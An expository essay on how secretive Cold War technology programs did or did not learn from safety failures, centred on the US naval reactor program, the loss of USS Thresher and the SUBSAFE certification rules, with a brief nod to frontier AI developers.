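# When secret technology programs learned safety and when they did not

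## What a closed program must do to learn from its mistakes

A closed program is a technology program that keeps its designs, operations and accidents secret from the public and most outside experts. Governments ran many of them during the Cold War to make nuclear weapons, put reactors in submarines and study disease as a weapon. All of them handled things that could kill their workers or people living nearby. Some grew safer with experience, while others repeated mistakes that their own engineers had already described in writing.

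Safety learning here means a lasting change in design, procedure or training that makes a known kind of failure less likely across the whole program. Six cases show how much safety learning is possible under secrecy: the US naval reactor program, the submarine safety program that the US Navy set up after losing USS Thresher, the biological weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, the Soviet Union's RBMK power reactors, the weapons reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, and the outside oversight that Congress later imposed on the US weapons plants. The issue now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of their work happens out of public view.

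### What secrecy takes away, and what it can leave

Most hazardous industries are safer partly because of people they do not employ. Outside experts find errors in published designs, injured workers sue, and competitors copy fixes. Courts order companies to hand over their files, or reporters get them first. A closed program loses these checks or keeps them in a weaker form.

The loss of outside experts has drawn the most comment. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on the US system, argues that errors from inadequate peer review may be among the most expensive results of classifying technical work. A classified report has few readers, and perhaps none of them knows the field well enough to check it. The secrecy task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology, had similarly concluded that classification could do more harm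 than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". Both works offer expert judgement backed by historical examples, but neither compares the number of errors in classified and open research. Quist also draws partly on the Board, so the two sources are not fully independent.

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, outsiders with a small part of the data identified a flaw that insiders had known about and left in place. Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna, but some western analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from the data they had. They looked for a missing mechanism and proposed that the emergency shutdown had at first added power. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect in 1987, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Soviet commission later stated that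 engineers at another plant had identified it in 1983.

Injured people can press a complaint only if they know what harmed them, and a closed program may keep that secret. The victims then lose redress, and the program loses information. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by European safety specialists, lists the exclusion of victims and witnesses from fact-finding among the causes of poor incident reports. The guide also describes how civil aviation, nuclear power and the process industries keep shared databases of accidents. A secret weapons program may have no domestic competitor to learn from, and it would not want to tell a foreign competitor with the same problem about its accidents.

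Courts have given little help. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request government records, but it exempts properly classified ones. As of 1986, Quist reports, no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a lower court's decision to reject an agency's claim that documents were classified. A 1995 appeal did go against the FBI, and Quist treats it as unique. Reporters do better, at least now and then. In 1988 the chairman of the committee that advised the US Department of Energy (DOE) on nuclear safety learned from a newspaper reporter that one of the department's own weapons reactors had failed to start properly. The department had known for a week. The story comes from congressional testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress: Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River,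 S.C.*

A closed program can still keep complete logs, drill its staff, pay for expensive repairs and answer to one person who can order a repair everywhere at once. An open industry with dozens of owners often has no one with that authority. Secrecy also does not always mean a shortage of talent. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that during the Second World War, when most of the best American scientists worked full time on classified research, even tightly restricted projects might have drawn on a wide enough range of minds. It thought this would be exceedingly difficult by 1970.

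How well a closed program learns from its mistakes depends much on how it restricts information internally. Under the "need to know" rule, people with the right clearance still see only what their own job requires. Quist describes how this can stop a scientist from fully discussing a problem with an equally cleared colleague in another group of the same organisation. A program may have no control over what is kept from foreign governments and the public, but it has more choice about its internal restrictions, which can keep a lesson from passing between two sites where it would be useful. The Defense Science Board accepted that the Pentagon had to restrict information about its weapons' weaknesses, especially before fixing them, but insisted that the restrictions must not keep people from recognising or fixing a weakness.

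### The five steps of learning

Learning from a mistake takes five steps: noticing an anomaly, reporting it, understanding it, making a change, and spreading that change to every site with the same problem. Researchers divide the process differently, into as many as eleven steps, but they agree that missing one step can make the others ineffective. ESReDA warns that "analysis is not learning"; a good investigation achieves nothing unless the system or people's behavior changes.

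A hypothetical program has four identical plants, A to D. Each has a cooling valve with a rubber seal that swells when hot, which sometimes makes the valve stick.

- **Notice.** At plant A the valve sticks, an operator hits it with a wrench, and it moves. She thinks no more about it, because old valves stick.
- **Report.** Suppose she does find it odd. Her shift earns a bonus for every month without an incident, so she leaves it out of the log.
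- **Understand.** Suppose she logs it. An engineer writes "operator closed valve too quickly" and files the report, and nobody checks his reasoning.
- **Change.** Suppose he finds the swollen seal and asks for a new one. The plant manager agrees, and puts the work off until after the production deadline, and then after the next one.
- **Spread.** Suppose plant A replaces the seal within a week. The drawings for plants B, C and D sit in another office under another clearance, and no one there hears about it.

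In all five versions, the valve at plant C sticks two years later, during an emergency. The sticking valve at plant A was a precursor, an earlier and milder event that shows the mechanism of a later accident. The five failures look identical from outside but need different remedies. For example, training operators harder will not help if the problem is in the drawings office.

Ordinary companies are also bad at learning from their mistakes. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) analysed answers from 303 Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. About 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% thought it planned remedies well, 51% thought it carried them out well, and 38% thought it evaluated the results well. Since each stage depends on the one before, the paper multiplied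 the shares (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08) and concluded that organisations use less than a tenth of their potential to learn.

That number is crude because it equates a share of respondents with a share of lessons and depends on the four answers being independent, when a firm that investigates well probably plans well too. The true loss may well be smaller. It is easier to believe that losses compound along the chain and that not all of them occur in the investigation, where organisations tend to put their effort. Respondents most often named evaluation (20%) and reporting (19%) as the main bottleneck. In three companies that Drupsteen and colleagues studied closely, fixes mostly stayed local, and managers did not apply the lessons to similar situations elsewhere in the organisation. None of these companies was a secret weapons program, so when a closed program fails to spread a fix,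 secrecy is only one possible cause.

### Four conditions that might protect the steps

**Technical culture** is the shared competence and habits, such as questioning anomalies, with which staff treat the technology. It should protect their ability to notice and understand problems. The operator with the wrench needed to know that a valve of that type should not stick, and the engineer who said she had closed it too fast needed a colleague who would ask how he knew. A closed program has to develop such colleagues itself. The Defense Science Board found that highly classified laboratories were having more and more trouble recruiting the most able people, and held that isolation and limited accountability to scientific peers were making the work worse.

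**Candid reporting** means prompt and complete accounts of errors and anomalies that reach people able to act on them. It protects the reporting step most directly, but it also helps with spreading, since another site can only act on a fault it has heard of. ESReDA's guide lists fear of reprisal, rewards for accident-free periods and the feeling that nothing comes of reports as things that suppress reporting. It advises managers to make clear where acceptable behaviour ends, so that people can admit an honest mistake without guessing at the consequences, but it does not recommend abolishing blame.

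An **independent safety authority** is a group inside the program that can refuse or stop work and does not answer to those responsible for output. Its main tool is stop-work authority, the recognised power to halt an operation until someone has settled a safety question. This should protect the step of changing something, because the manager of plant A cannot put off the seal. If the authority covers all four plants, it also protects the step of spreading. It needs its own technical skill. Peach reported that the DOE's safety branch at Savannah River had endorsed a contractor's explanation of the 1988 start-up trouble, although the branch's chief said that his group lacked the expertise and resources to verify the analysis.

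**Outside leverage** is the power of a body beyond the program's control to see its records and penalize unsafe conduct. It matters most for changing and spreading, when the program's own leaders are the obstacle and an internal authority would have to overrule its employer. Without it, the program is left with self-regulation, in which the body that runs the hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. GAO's *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987) says an oversight body must be independent, have strong technical expertise, be able to review safety at the facilities, have clear authority to force compliance, and give the public access to its findings. GAO was still using much the same list in 2008. Only public access conflicts outright with secrecy, since inspectors with security clearances could meet the other four requirements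 without publishing their findings.

This matching of conditions to steps is a hypothesis to test against the cases. A program could meet none of the conditions and still have few accidents, through luck or because mistakes with its technology rarely caused them.

### Three measures of whether a program learned

Accident counts are a poor guide to whether a program is learning. Serious accidents are rare, so a few years without one prove little, and a short list of minor incidents may only mean, as ESReDA points out, that people have stopped reporting them. A rise in reports can even be a good sign. Three other measures track the five steps more closely, where the record is detailed enough to use them.

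*Recurrence* is about whether the same failure happened again after the program had a record of it. Failures count as the same only if they share a mechanism. A stuck valve at plant A and a burst pipe at plant C would count if a swollen seal caused both, but two fires with unrelated causes would not.

*Time from warning to fix* is the interval between the first recorded sign of a hazard and the change that removes or controls it. If a valve needs a new seal, the interval ends when the seal is installed, not when someone writes a memo promising it. The measure can make a program with bad records look quick, because a hazard that nobody wrote down has no starting date.

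*Spread of the fix* is the share of sister sites that received the change and how long it took to reach them. This is often the hardest to find out, because an investigation usually covers only the site of the accident.

### How a nuclear reactor works

Several of the cases involve reactor behavior, and a little physics is enough to understand most of them. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, it releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, creating a chain reaction. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. When *k* is 1, the power holds steady and engineers call the reactor critical, which does not imply danger. Power rises when *k* is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. Reactivity, defined as (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures how far the reactor is from steady power, and is positive when power is rising and negative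 when it is falling.

A small share of the neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, comes out late, with delays from a fraction of a second to about a minute. Control of the reactor depends on this delay. Engineers call an amount of reactivity equal to that share one dollar, and a hundredth of it a cent. Below a dollar, the chain reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Above a dollar, it can grow without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Peach told Congress that raising power at a safe rate normally takes a few cents.

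Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons. Operators lower reactivity by pushing the rods into the core and raise it by pulling them out. In an emergency, the operators or an automatic system insert the rods all at once, which engineers call a scram. To stop a fast surge, the rods must move quickly and begin absorbing neutrons as soon as they start moving.

Xenon-135 is a gas that forms in reactor fuel after fission, mostly from the decay of iodine-135, and it absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, the iodine already in the fuel keeps turning into xenon for hours, but fewer neutrons remain to destroy it, so xenon builds up and lowers reactivity. To keep the reactor running, operators must then pull out more and more control rods, which can make the core hard to control. If they instead shut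 the reactor down, most of the xenon decays within two or three days.

### The limits of the evidence

Most of what is known about closed programs comes from declassified records, leaks, and the programs' own accounts. More records have been declassified over time, and *Responsible Openness*, a review of secrecy at the US Department of Energy, credits the department with very significant progress in releasing once-classified material. But the department chose what to release, and the records leave out any hazard that its staff never wrote down.

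A program's account of its own accident can mislead even expert readers. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers wrote that normal safety procedures at Chernobyl forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts of heat output. Soviet experts had told them this in conversation. The claim implied that the operators, who had run the reactor below that level, had broken the rules. Six years later the advisers withdrew it because the design, regulations and operating instructions had contained no such limit.

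The distortion also differs from case to case. Disasters bring investigators who can demand documents and question witnesses, so outsiders help document failures in detail. Programs that avoid disaster seldom face such scrutiny, so accounts of their success come largely from the people who ran them. Admissions that damage a program therefore deserve more trust than its claims of a clean record. A clean record is most credible when the program could hardly have hidden an accident, such as the loss of a submarine.

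## The US naval reactor program

The US naval reactor program claims the cleanest safety record of the six cases, and most of the evidence comes from the program itself. It has put reactors into submarines, aircraft carriers and cruisers since USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in 1955. Much about the reactors remains secret. A Washington office called Naval Reactors approves their design, buys the equipment, writes the operating procedures, helps choose the crews and decides what is safe.

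Two insider accounts describe how the office works. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it until 1982, gave the fuller one to a House subcommittee two months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian power plant in Pennsylvania. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, warned the members against looking for a gimmick. He said that an admiral whose ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of a single procedure, and it had not helped. In 2003 two senior program officials gave a shorter account to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at the nuclear weapons plants. Some of the Board's past and present members and staff had worked in the program, so the audience was friendly. Both accounts are better evidence of how the program was meant to work than of how often it worked that way.

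### One person, two agencies

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a small group to study whether a reactor could drive a ship. They concluded that it could, but the Navy could not build one alone because Congress had just given reactor development to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to *History of Naval Reactors*, an online history of the program, the AEC decided at the end of 1947 to concentrate all reactor development at its Argonne laboratory, which started a long fight over who would lead. The Navy set up its own Naval Reactors Branch in August 1948. In February 1949 Rickover also became head of the AEC's Naval Reactors Branch, and from then on he worked for both the Navy and the AEC.

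Rickover had wanted this arrangement because he thought the work would fail if one person answered for reactors in the Navy and another in the AEC, or if separate admirals ran research, construction, training and repair. When several people share responsibility, he argued, nobody can say afterwards who was responsible. The two posts let him order a laboratory to investigate a fault, a shipyard to repair it and the crews to change their procedures. They also gave him a base outside the Navy. In 1979 he said that Congress and the AEC had backed him throughout, and that the Navy and the Department of Defense had done so less consistently.

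The arrangement was built around Rickover and could have ended when he left. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a tribute by the head of the program's parent agency, says that Rickover retired at 82 "only when forced to do so" and that much of the Navy despised him. The day after Rickover retired, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344. It kept a single director for both halves of the program, which by then were under the Navy and the DOE, and gave the director an eight-year term. It also made the director responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal, with authority to set and enforce the program's own safety standards. Congress kept the order in force with a 1984 statute and wrote its terms more firmly into law in 1999.

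The director's eight-year term is long for a naval post. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper by Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer who later joined the Safety Board's staff, puts the usual Navy tour at three to four years. A director who expects to stay for eight years is more likely to be in office when a shortcut goes wrong. Not every director has served the full term. Kinnaird McKee, Rickover's successor, served six years, and John Richardson left after three to become head of the Navy. The law allows a civilian director, but all seven since Rickover have been admirals. In 2026 the Navy began moving about 70% of the functions and staff of the command that houses Naval Reactors to new purchasing offices. The effect on the program is not yet public.

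### How problems reach the director

In 2003 the program's headquarters had about 380 staff, roughly half of them engineers. It was responsible for 103 reactors, the same number that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversaw in civilian power plants. It also directed two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, supervised the nuclear work of shipyards, and bought parts from more than 900 suppliers.

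With so few people, headquarters depends on others to report problems through several channels. News of a reactor problem on a ship goes to more than one person at headquarters, as well as to the shipyard's managers, the program's field office at the yard and usually the main contractor. The officials compared this to a race in which each person tries to inform the others first. Anyone tempted to withhold bad news has to assume that the director will hear it from someone else and ask why they withheld it.

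In Rickover's day, much of this reporting was done by letter. His field offices wrote to him every week about the problems they had seen and what they were doing about them. So did certain contractor managers and the senior naval officers at the land-based training reactors. Captains of nuclear ships wrote periodically about their propulsion plants and the training they had given. In 2003 the director still read such letters and often replied with questions or orders. The program told captains not to assume that something odd was all right or that headquarters already knew about it.

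In a few examples, reports led to changes. In about 1977 Rickover learned that electronics technicians lacked the skills to maintain reactor equipment and set up a five-week repair course at two training sites. In 2003 engineers spent about 36 hours evaluating a question about an electrical circuit, then restricted how crews could operate the plant. Others worked overtime on a permanent modification that would make the restriction unnecessary. Going from warning to temporary control in about 36 hours is very fast, but the officials picked the example themselves and did not say how long the permanent change took.

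The program is also well placed to spread a fix. Headquarters approves almost every detail of design and procedure, and according to Rickover it built the lessons from each plant into all the others. In the hypothetical program with the sticking valve, the engineers who heard about the valve in plant A would also have the drawings for plants B, C and D. Standard designs also help. In 1979 the S5W was the most common type of reactor plant in the fleet, so a single correction could apply to many submarines.

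### Stopping work and refusing exceptions

Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards, and they can order work to stop. If a representative shuts down a training reactor over a safety problem, the reactor can restart only when the director agrees. Those who run the reactor must first explain to him what went wrong and why their correction is good enough. Lesser hazards can be settled locally, as when a representative stops a job because workers lack fall protection. The DOE's representatives at the weapons plants had much weaker powers.

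The officials said that stop orders were rare because sites usually halted the work themselves, knowing how serious it would look if the representative had to do it. This is plausible, and it would mean that the power to stop work helps mostly by prompting sites to act first. But orders would also be rare if representatives were reluctant to give them, and the officials did not say how often either sites or representatives had stopped work.

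Headquarters also refuses waivers by default. A waiver lets one site ignore a rule that others must follow, and if a program grants many, its staff may no longer know which rules are in force. When a request seems reasonable, headquarters usually concludes that it wrote the rule too narrowly and broadens it for everyone. This keeps the written rules close to actual practice, but it can also loosen a safety rule across the whole fleet, so making the right decision depends heavily on the engineers involved.

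The headquarters engineers responsible for a technical requirement also audit how it works in practice; there is no separate corps of auditors. They can judge whether a deviation matters and tell one site how another solved the same problem. Before they arrive, the site has to assess itself, and the local field office has to review that assessment. During a radiation drill, for example, the auditors watch the workers and check whether the site's own monitors notice the workers' mistakes. If the auditors find a problem that the site missed, they count the omission as a further fault.

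Visits by engineers guard well against a site that breaks the rules or hides its weaknesses. They are less likely to catch a bad rule, because the visiting engineer may have written it.

A member of the Board's staff asked how the program avoided delays with so much central control. The officials answered that they ranked problems by urgency and tracked every letter that needed a reply. If a ship could not wait for a full answer, headquarters gave it cautious temporary guidance, which engineers might relax after further study.

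### Engineers who are expected to argue

All of this depends on headquarters knowing as much as the companies it supervises. Krahn calls the program's method "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" practised by the rest of the DOE. An office that only manages has to accept a contractor's analysis, as the DOE's safety branch at Savannah River did in 1988, or hire someone else to check it. Naval Reactors wanted its own engineers to be able to find mistakes in a contractor's analysis.

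The program had to train its own engineers. Rickover thought that nobody could master a nuclear job in an ordinary naval tour, so he kept extending his officers' assignments. According to Krahn, this ruined their chances of promotion, and many resigned to stay on as civilians or left the program. From the 1960s, the headquarters recruited mostly new graduates. They took an introductory course and then a graduate-level course in nuclear engineering, which ended with the design of a complete reactor. The reactor had to be able to shut down safely even with one control rod stuck outside the core.

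Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, as his successors have done since. In 1979, officers trained for six months in the classroom, with about 700 hours of instruction, and then for six months at a working reactor on land. Rickover rejected simulators for the reactor training because an instructor could undo any mistake by resetting a switch. The school allowed no multiple-choice questions. To qualify on the reactor, a student needed about a thousand signatures from instructors and had to pass written and oral examinations. Any one member of the oral board could fail him. About 12% of officers and 20% of enlisted sailors failed academically during the year. Those who passed had to qualify again aboard their ships, and every two years after that.

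Rickover had everyone at headquarters wear civilian clothes, so that a very junior officer who understood metals could argue with a captain who did not. One official, who had come in as a civilian, said that he could not tell who belonged to the Navy. Colleagues soon learn each other's rank, so clothes alone would not make them equals in an argument, but the custom reminded people that seniority was not supposed to settle technical disputes. The director in 2003, Admiral Frank Bowman, expected his staff to bring him dissenting views and was often incredulous when they reported that everybody agreed.

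Training nearly everyone inside one organisation produces common standards and long memories, but the staff may also share the same blind spots. The program tried to offset this by following outside research and adapting NRC requirements for warships. It still had fewer people who had learned their trade elsewhere and could say from experience that another way was better.

### Designer and regulator at once

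Naval Reactors must deliver reactors that drive warships, and it also rules on whether those reactors are safe. A safety department usually reviews other people's designs, has no production target, and can reject a design without failing at its own job. The Navy's submarine safety program divides the delivery and safety roles between separate authorities.

The Naval Reactors office is independent of the fleet, so an admiral who needs a submarine at sea next week does not control the person who decides whether its reactor may run. But that person, the office's director, is also responsible for the program's output, so the program regulates its own design work.

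The builders of the S1W, the land-based prototype for the Nautilus reactor, fitted it with so many interlocks that it could not run. Interlocks are devices that block operation or shut the reactor down when a condition is not met. Rickover decided that he had to give up some protection to get the reactor running, and he disabled some of them. One of the officials told the story in 2003 as an example of sound judgement, and the reactor's later success supports that view. Too many interlocks can also be a hazard if crews learn to work around them. But Rickover was the person who most needed the reactor to work, and no separate safety office inside the program could have overruled him if he had misjudged which interlocks mattered.

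Rickover usually handled this conflict by building safety into the design so early that nobody could easily trade it away later. He chose ordinary water as the coolant because engineers understood it well. His designers planned for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones and wanted the plant to stay stable in an expected disturbance even if the operator did nothing at first. They built a full prototype on land before sending a design to sea. When others pressed him to cut radiation shielding to save weight, he replied that taking 100 tons of it off a typical submarine would make the submarine only 2% lighter and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

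He also argued that people in charge must "face the facts and brutally make needed changes", whatever the cost and delay. The program did this with USS Seawolf, the second nuclear submarine. Its reactor was cooled by liquid sodium, which reacts dangerously with water. The reactor ran successfully for two years, but the steam generators leaked. Although Naval Reactors had developed the design itself, it admitted the mistake, gave up on sodium, and by 1960 had the plant replaced with a water-cooled one.

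The companies that ran the two laboratories had little financial reason to cut corners. They earned a fee set in advance according to the amount of work, with no bonus for finishing early, and they hoped to have their contracts renewed every five or ten years. Shipbuilders did have incentives tied to cost and schedule, which the officials considered unavoidable in such complicated work. One official observed that the safest reactor was one that was shut down, and they acknowledged that headquarters was also under pressure to do more with less.

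The case for combining the roles is that the person who understands the machine best makes the decision and cannot blame anyone else for the result. The arrangement depends heavily on that person's judgment. The program selects and trains its leaders with great care, but it has no internal check on a director who is confident and wrong.

### Checks from outside the office

Congress and the fleets provided some of the independent oversight that the program itself lacked. Congress was Rickover's main protector, but it also controlled his funding and could question him in public. At first his own staff examined every nuclear ship's crew once a year. In 1967 the Navy gave this work to examining boards attached to the commanders of the Atlantic and Pacific fleets. By 1979 the boards were carrying out more than 180 examinations a year, watching emergency drills and inspecting plants, records and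 training. They did not report to the captains whose crews they examined. But all their members had trained in the program, and Rickover reviewed their results.

The NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, also reviewed the safety of the Navy's operating nuclear ships. These reviewers had not designed the plants, and they knew how civilian reactors had failed. But they could only advise, because Naval Reactors kept the authority to set and enforce standards. The NRC has more leverage over a power company, whose licence it can suspend.

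The program also reported each year how much radioactivity its ships and bases released and how much radiation its workers received. A secret program does not have to publish such figures, but Naval Reactors had little choice about reporting releases, because nuclear ships visit harbours at home and abroad, where the authorities can take their own samples. The reports gave outsiders figures to check without revealing how the reactors worked.

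In 1991 GAO told Congress that it had examined the program's laboratories and land-based reactor sites and found no significant deficiencies in their environmental, health and safety practices. This finding carries more weight than one from the program's admirers would, because GAO had spent years criticising the weapons plants of the same department, the DOE. The review did not cover how crews ran their reactors at sea.

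### How much the clean record proves

In 1979 Rickover said that there had never been an accident involving a naval reactor, or a release of radioactivity with a significant effect on the environment. In 2026 Williams made a similar claim covering more than 179 million miles of travel under nuclear power. Both spoke for the program, and their claims depend on what they counted as an accident. USS Thresher sank with its reactor and everyone aboard in 1963, and USS Scorpion, another nuclear submarine, was lost in 1968. The Navy does not count either loss as a reactor accident. Williams also limited his claim to vessels and to events that harmed people or the environment, so it does not rule out minor faults or faults at prototypes on land.

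Even if the program truly had no accidents, that record sets only a loose upper limit on its accident rate. By 1979 the program had accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years, one reactor-year being one reactor in operation for a year. When *n* reactor-years pass without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a rate that high would leave a 5% chance of seeing none. For 1,800 reactor-years, the limit is one accident in 600 reactor-years, so the record could not rule out one accident every four years among the 153 reactors in Rickover's charge. If at least 100 reactors ran in each of the next 24 years, the total passed 4,000 reactor-years by 2003, and the limit fell to roughly one accident in 1,400. These estimates assume that all the reactors had the same accident rate and that the program's report of no accidents is correct.

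The radiation figures are better evidence of learning because people are exposed every day, so a trend can be seen without a disaster. In 1978 the crews and shipyard workers together received about a quarter of the radiation they had received in the peak year, 1966. The number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled, so exposure per ship had fallen to about an eighth. In each of the eight years to 1978, the program reported releasing less than 0.002 curies of gamma-emitting radioactivity, excluding tritium, within 12 miles of shore. The program made all these measurements itself, but faking the trend would have required many people at many sites to falsify records for years.

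People in the program have falsified records, at least on a smaller scale. In September 2007 a routine examination found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for about a month and invented the results. The checks matter because badly controlled water corrodes the plant. The Navy disclosed the falsification in October and said the reactor was undamaged. It punished members of the crew and removed the captain. For several weeks, the captain and everyone above him had received false reports, and having many reporting routes does not help when they all rely on the same false log.

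The second case lasted much longer. In early 2014 a sailor at the program's training site near Charleston, South Carolina, reported that someone had offered him the answers to the qualification examination for engineering watch supervisor, the most senior enlisted position on watch in a reactor plant. The head of the Navy and the director of Naval Reactors publicly announced an investigation. It found that enlisted instructors had been sharing answers for at least seven years, and it implicated 78 sailors. By August the Navy was expelling 34 of them.

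Rickover had foreseen that students might cheat. In 1979 his training sites limited how often examiners could reuse a question, and embossed certain signatures to make forgery harder. Neither these measures nor the audits, field representatives and weekly letters exposed the cheating ring at Charleston. The cheating went on at a site that belonged to Naval Reactors, under instructors who had passed its courses, until one sailor refused the answers and told his superiors.

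## The submarine safety program after the loss of USS Thresher

Naval Reactors controlled the reactor plant of a nuclear submarine, but other Navy offices were responsible for most of the rest, including many of the pipes that carried seawater. In May 1961 a one-inch pipe aboard the new submarine USS Thresher failed at a faulty joint. Rickover responded by requiring welded joints in every nuclear system exposed to seawater, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, but pipes outside his authority still had the older type of joint. Thresher sank two years later, and Navy investigators thought one of these older joints had probably failed.

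### How Thresher sank

Thresher was the first of a class built to dive much deeper than earlier submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute (2023), a private society for naval professionals, gives Thresher's test depth (its maximum intended operating depth) as 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for its predecessors. After nine months of repairs and alterations, Thresher left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine for sea trials on 9 April 1963.

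The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) describes what happened the next morning. At 7:47 Thresher's crew told their escort ship, USS Skylark, that they were starting a deep dive. At 9:11 the pumps that circulated water through the reactor stopped running at high speed, and the Navy's underwater listening system picked up the change. Two minutes later the crew reported "minor difficulties" by underwater telephone and said they were trying to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Skylark received two more garbled messages. At 9:18 the listening system recorded a noise like a collapsing hull. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

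The court thought it most likely that seawater had entered the engine room through a hole two to five inches wide and that an electrical fault had then shut down the reactor. It also blamed poor emergency procedures and a weak air system that was prone to freezing. At 700 feet, a two-inch hole would let in about 8 tons of water a minute. The drain pump could remove about 1 ton a minute and compressed air could displace about 12, so the crew might keep up. A four-inch hole would let in about 32 tons a minute, more than the pump and air could handle together. Water would enter faster at greater depths.

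The designers had sized the air system for blowing the tanks at periscope depth, and the specifications did not require a test of a full blow. After the loss, the court ordered a test on a sister ship, USS Tinosa. In about thirty seconds, ice blocked strainers in the air line and burst them.

Some outsiders doubt that a pipe burst. A volunteer research team, publishing through the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that neither Skylark nor the listening system picked up the loud noise that major flooding should make. The team suspects that smaller leaks had made the submarine too heavy, so she sank once her reactor shut down. The court had also finished its work before the Navy found and photographed the wreck. The Navy stands by the court's conclusions. In both accounts, Thresher lost propulsion and could not empty her tanks.

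Naval Reactors already had a procedure that might have helped Thresher. Heat left in a reactor after a shutdown can make enough steam to drive a submarine upwards for a few minutes, and Rickover testified that this would have brought Thresher to the surface. He had authorised the method for a missile submarine, USS George Washington, but Thresher's instructions required the crew to shut off the steam. Although Naval Reactors controlled procedures centrally, it had failed to extend this one to the submarines that dived deepest, and it approved the method for all its submarines only after the loss.

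### Warnings about the joints

Thresher's pipes had silver-brazed joints, which shipyard workers make by melting a silver alloy into the gap between two pieces of pipe. Such joints had recently failed on six submarines after passing pressure tests. One failure, aboard USS Barbel while Portsmouth was still building Thresher, exposed weaknesses in how the yard made and checked its joints. Workers then inspected Thresher's joints by eye, struck them with mallets and tested them under pressure, but did not replace many.

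In early 1962 the yard gained a better method, which used ultrasound to measure how well the alloy had bonded. It tried this on another submarine, USS Skipjack, and 71 of 284 joints failed the test. The yard already suspected some of these joints, but of the 109 it had picked at random, 18 (about 17%) failed. The president of the court asked Captain John Guerry, an officer at the yard, whether these results had made management worry about Thresher's coming overhaul. Guerry said he did not believe they had. In November 1962 Thresher's captain wrote that the most dangerous condition in the ship was the risk of flooding at or near test depth.

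Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the yard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound during the overhaul and found 14% substandard. At that rate, the ship would have had more than 400 substandard joints as she prepared to dive to her limit. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 250 to 600, and the tested joints may not have been typical.

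The yard tested only as far as it could without delaying the ship, and it assigned a single team to the old joints. Guerry admitted that the team had let paperwork slow it down, because on Thresher it had to identify and record each joint, which nobody had done on Skipjack. The admiral commanding the yard received weekly progress reports, so he could see how slowly the testing was going.

He and other senior officers accepted this because Thresher's old joints had survived about 40 dives to test depth, a series of underwater explosions set off to test the ship, and pressure tests in the yard, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. They reasoned that such joints must be sound, and there was some evidence for this. Before the explosions, another yard had found eight of 115 joints in her hydraulic systems below standard. The Bureau of Ships, the Navy's design and construction office,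 let six of them stay, and all six held. But a joint that has survived 40 dives may still fail on the next one, and the joints that failed on other submarines had also passed pressure tests.

The Navy had completed two of the five steps of learning, noticing the hazard and reporting it. It also understood enough to worry about the joints, but it failed to make the change. The first fleet-wide certification rules came 31 months after the pipe failure aboard Thresher in May 1961.

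### Proof on paper

The Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines and set up the submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, in June 1963. The certification rules followed on 20 December. They are meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the sea stays out and that the submarine can recover if water gets in. The second aim makes the program useful even if the court was wrong about the burst pipe. New submarines, for example, got an emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter route with fewer obstructions.

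SUBSAFE applies only to the parts of a submarine inside a boundary, which engineers define for each class in a set of books. The boundary includes the hull, the pipes that hold seawater, and whatever the crew needs to get back to the surface. Other programs cover weapons, fire and the reactor, so a submarine that meets every SUBSAFE rule can still have a fire. Limiting the strictest rules to certain parts gives staff less reason to treat those rules as a formality.

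Every part within the boundary needs "objective quality evidence", a record of checkable facts about how it was made, installed or tested. This can be a weld form, a pressure-test result or a signed assembly record, but not the word of a respected welder. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the work, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Thresher's records were so poor that the court had struggled to find out which joints the yard had even pressure-tested. SUBSAFE required the kind of record-keeping that had slowed the ultrasound team.

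A new submarine, or one leaving a major overhaul, needs certification of its design, materials, fabrication and testing before it can begin sea trials. After the trials, it must pass another review before it can operate without restrictions. If a repair disturbs anything inside the certification boundary, the workers must document the job and prove they have restored the part to its certified condition. The Navy also sets dates for repeat inspections, and if a crew misses one, the submarine may have to stay on the surface.

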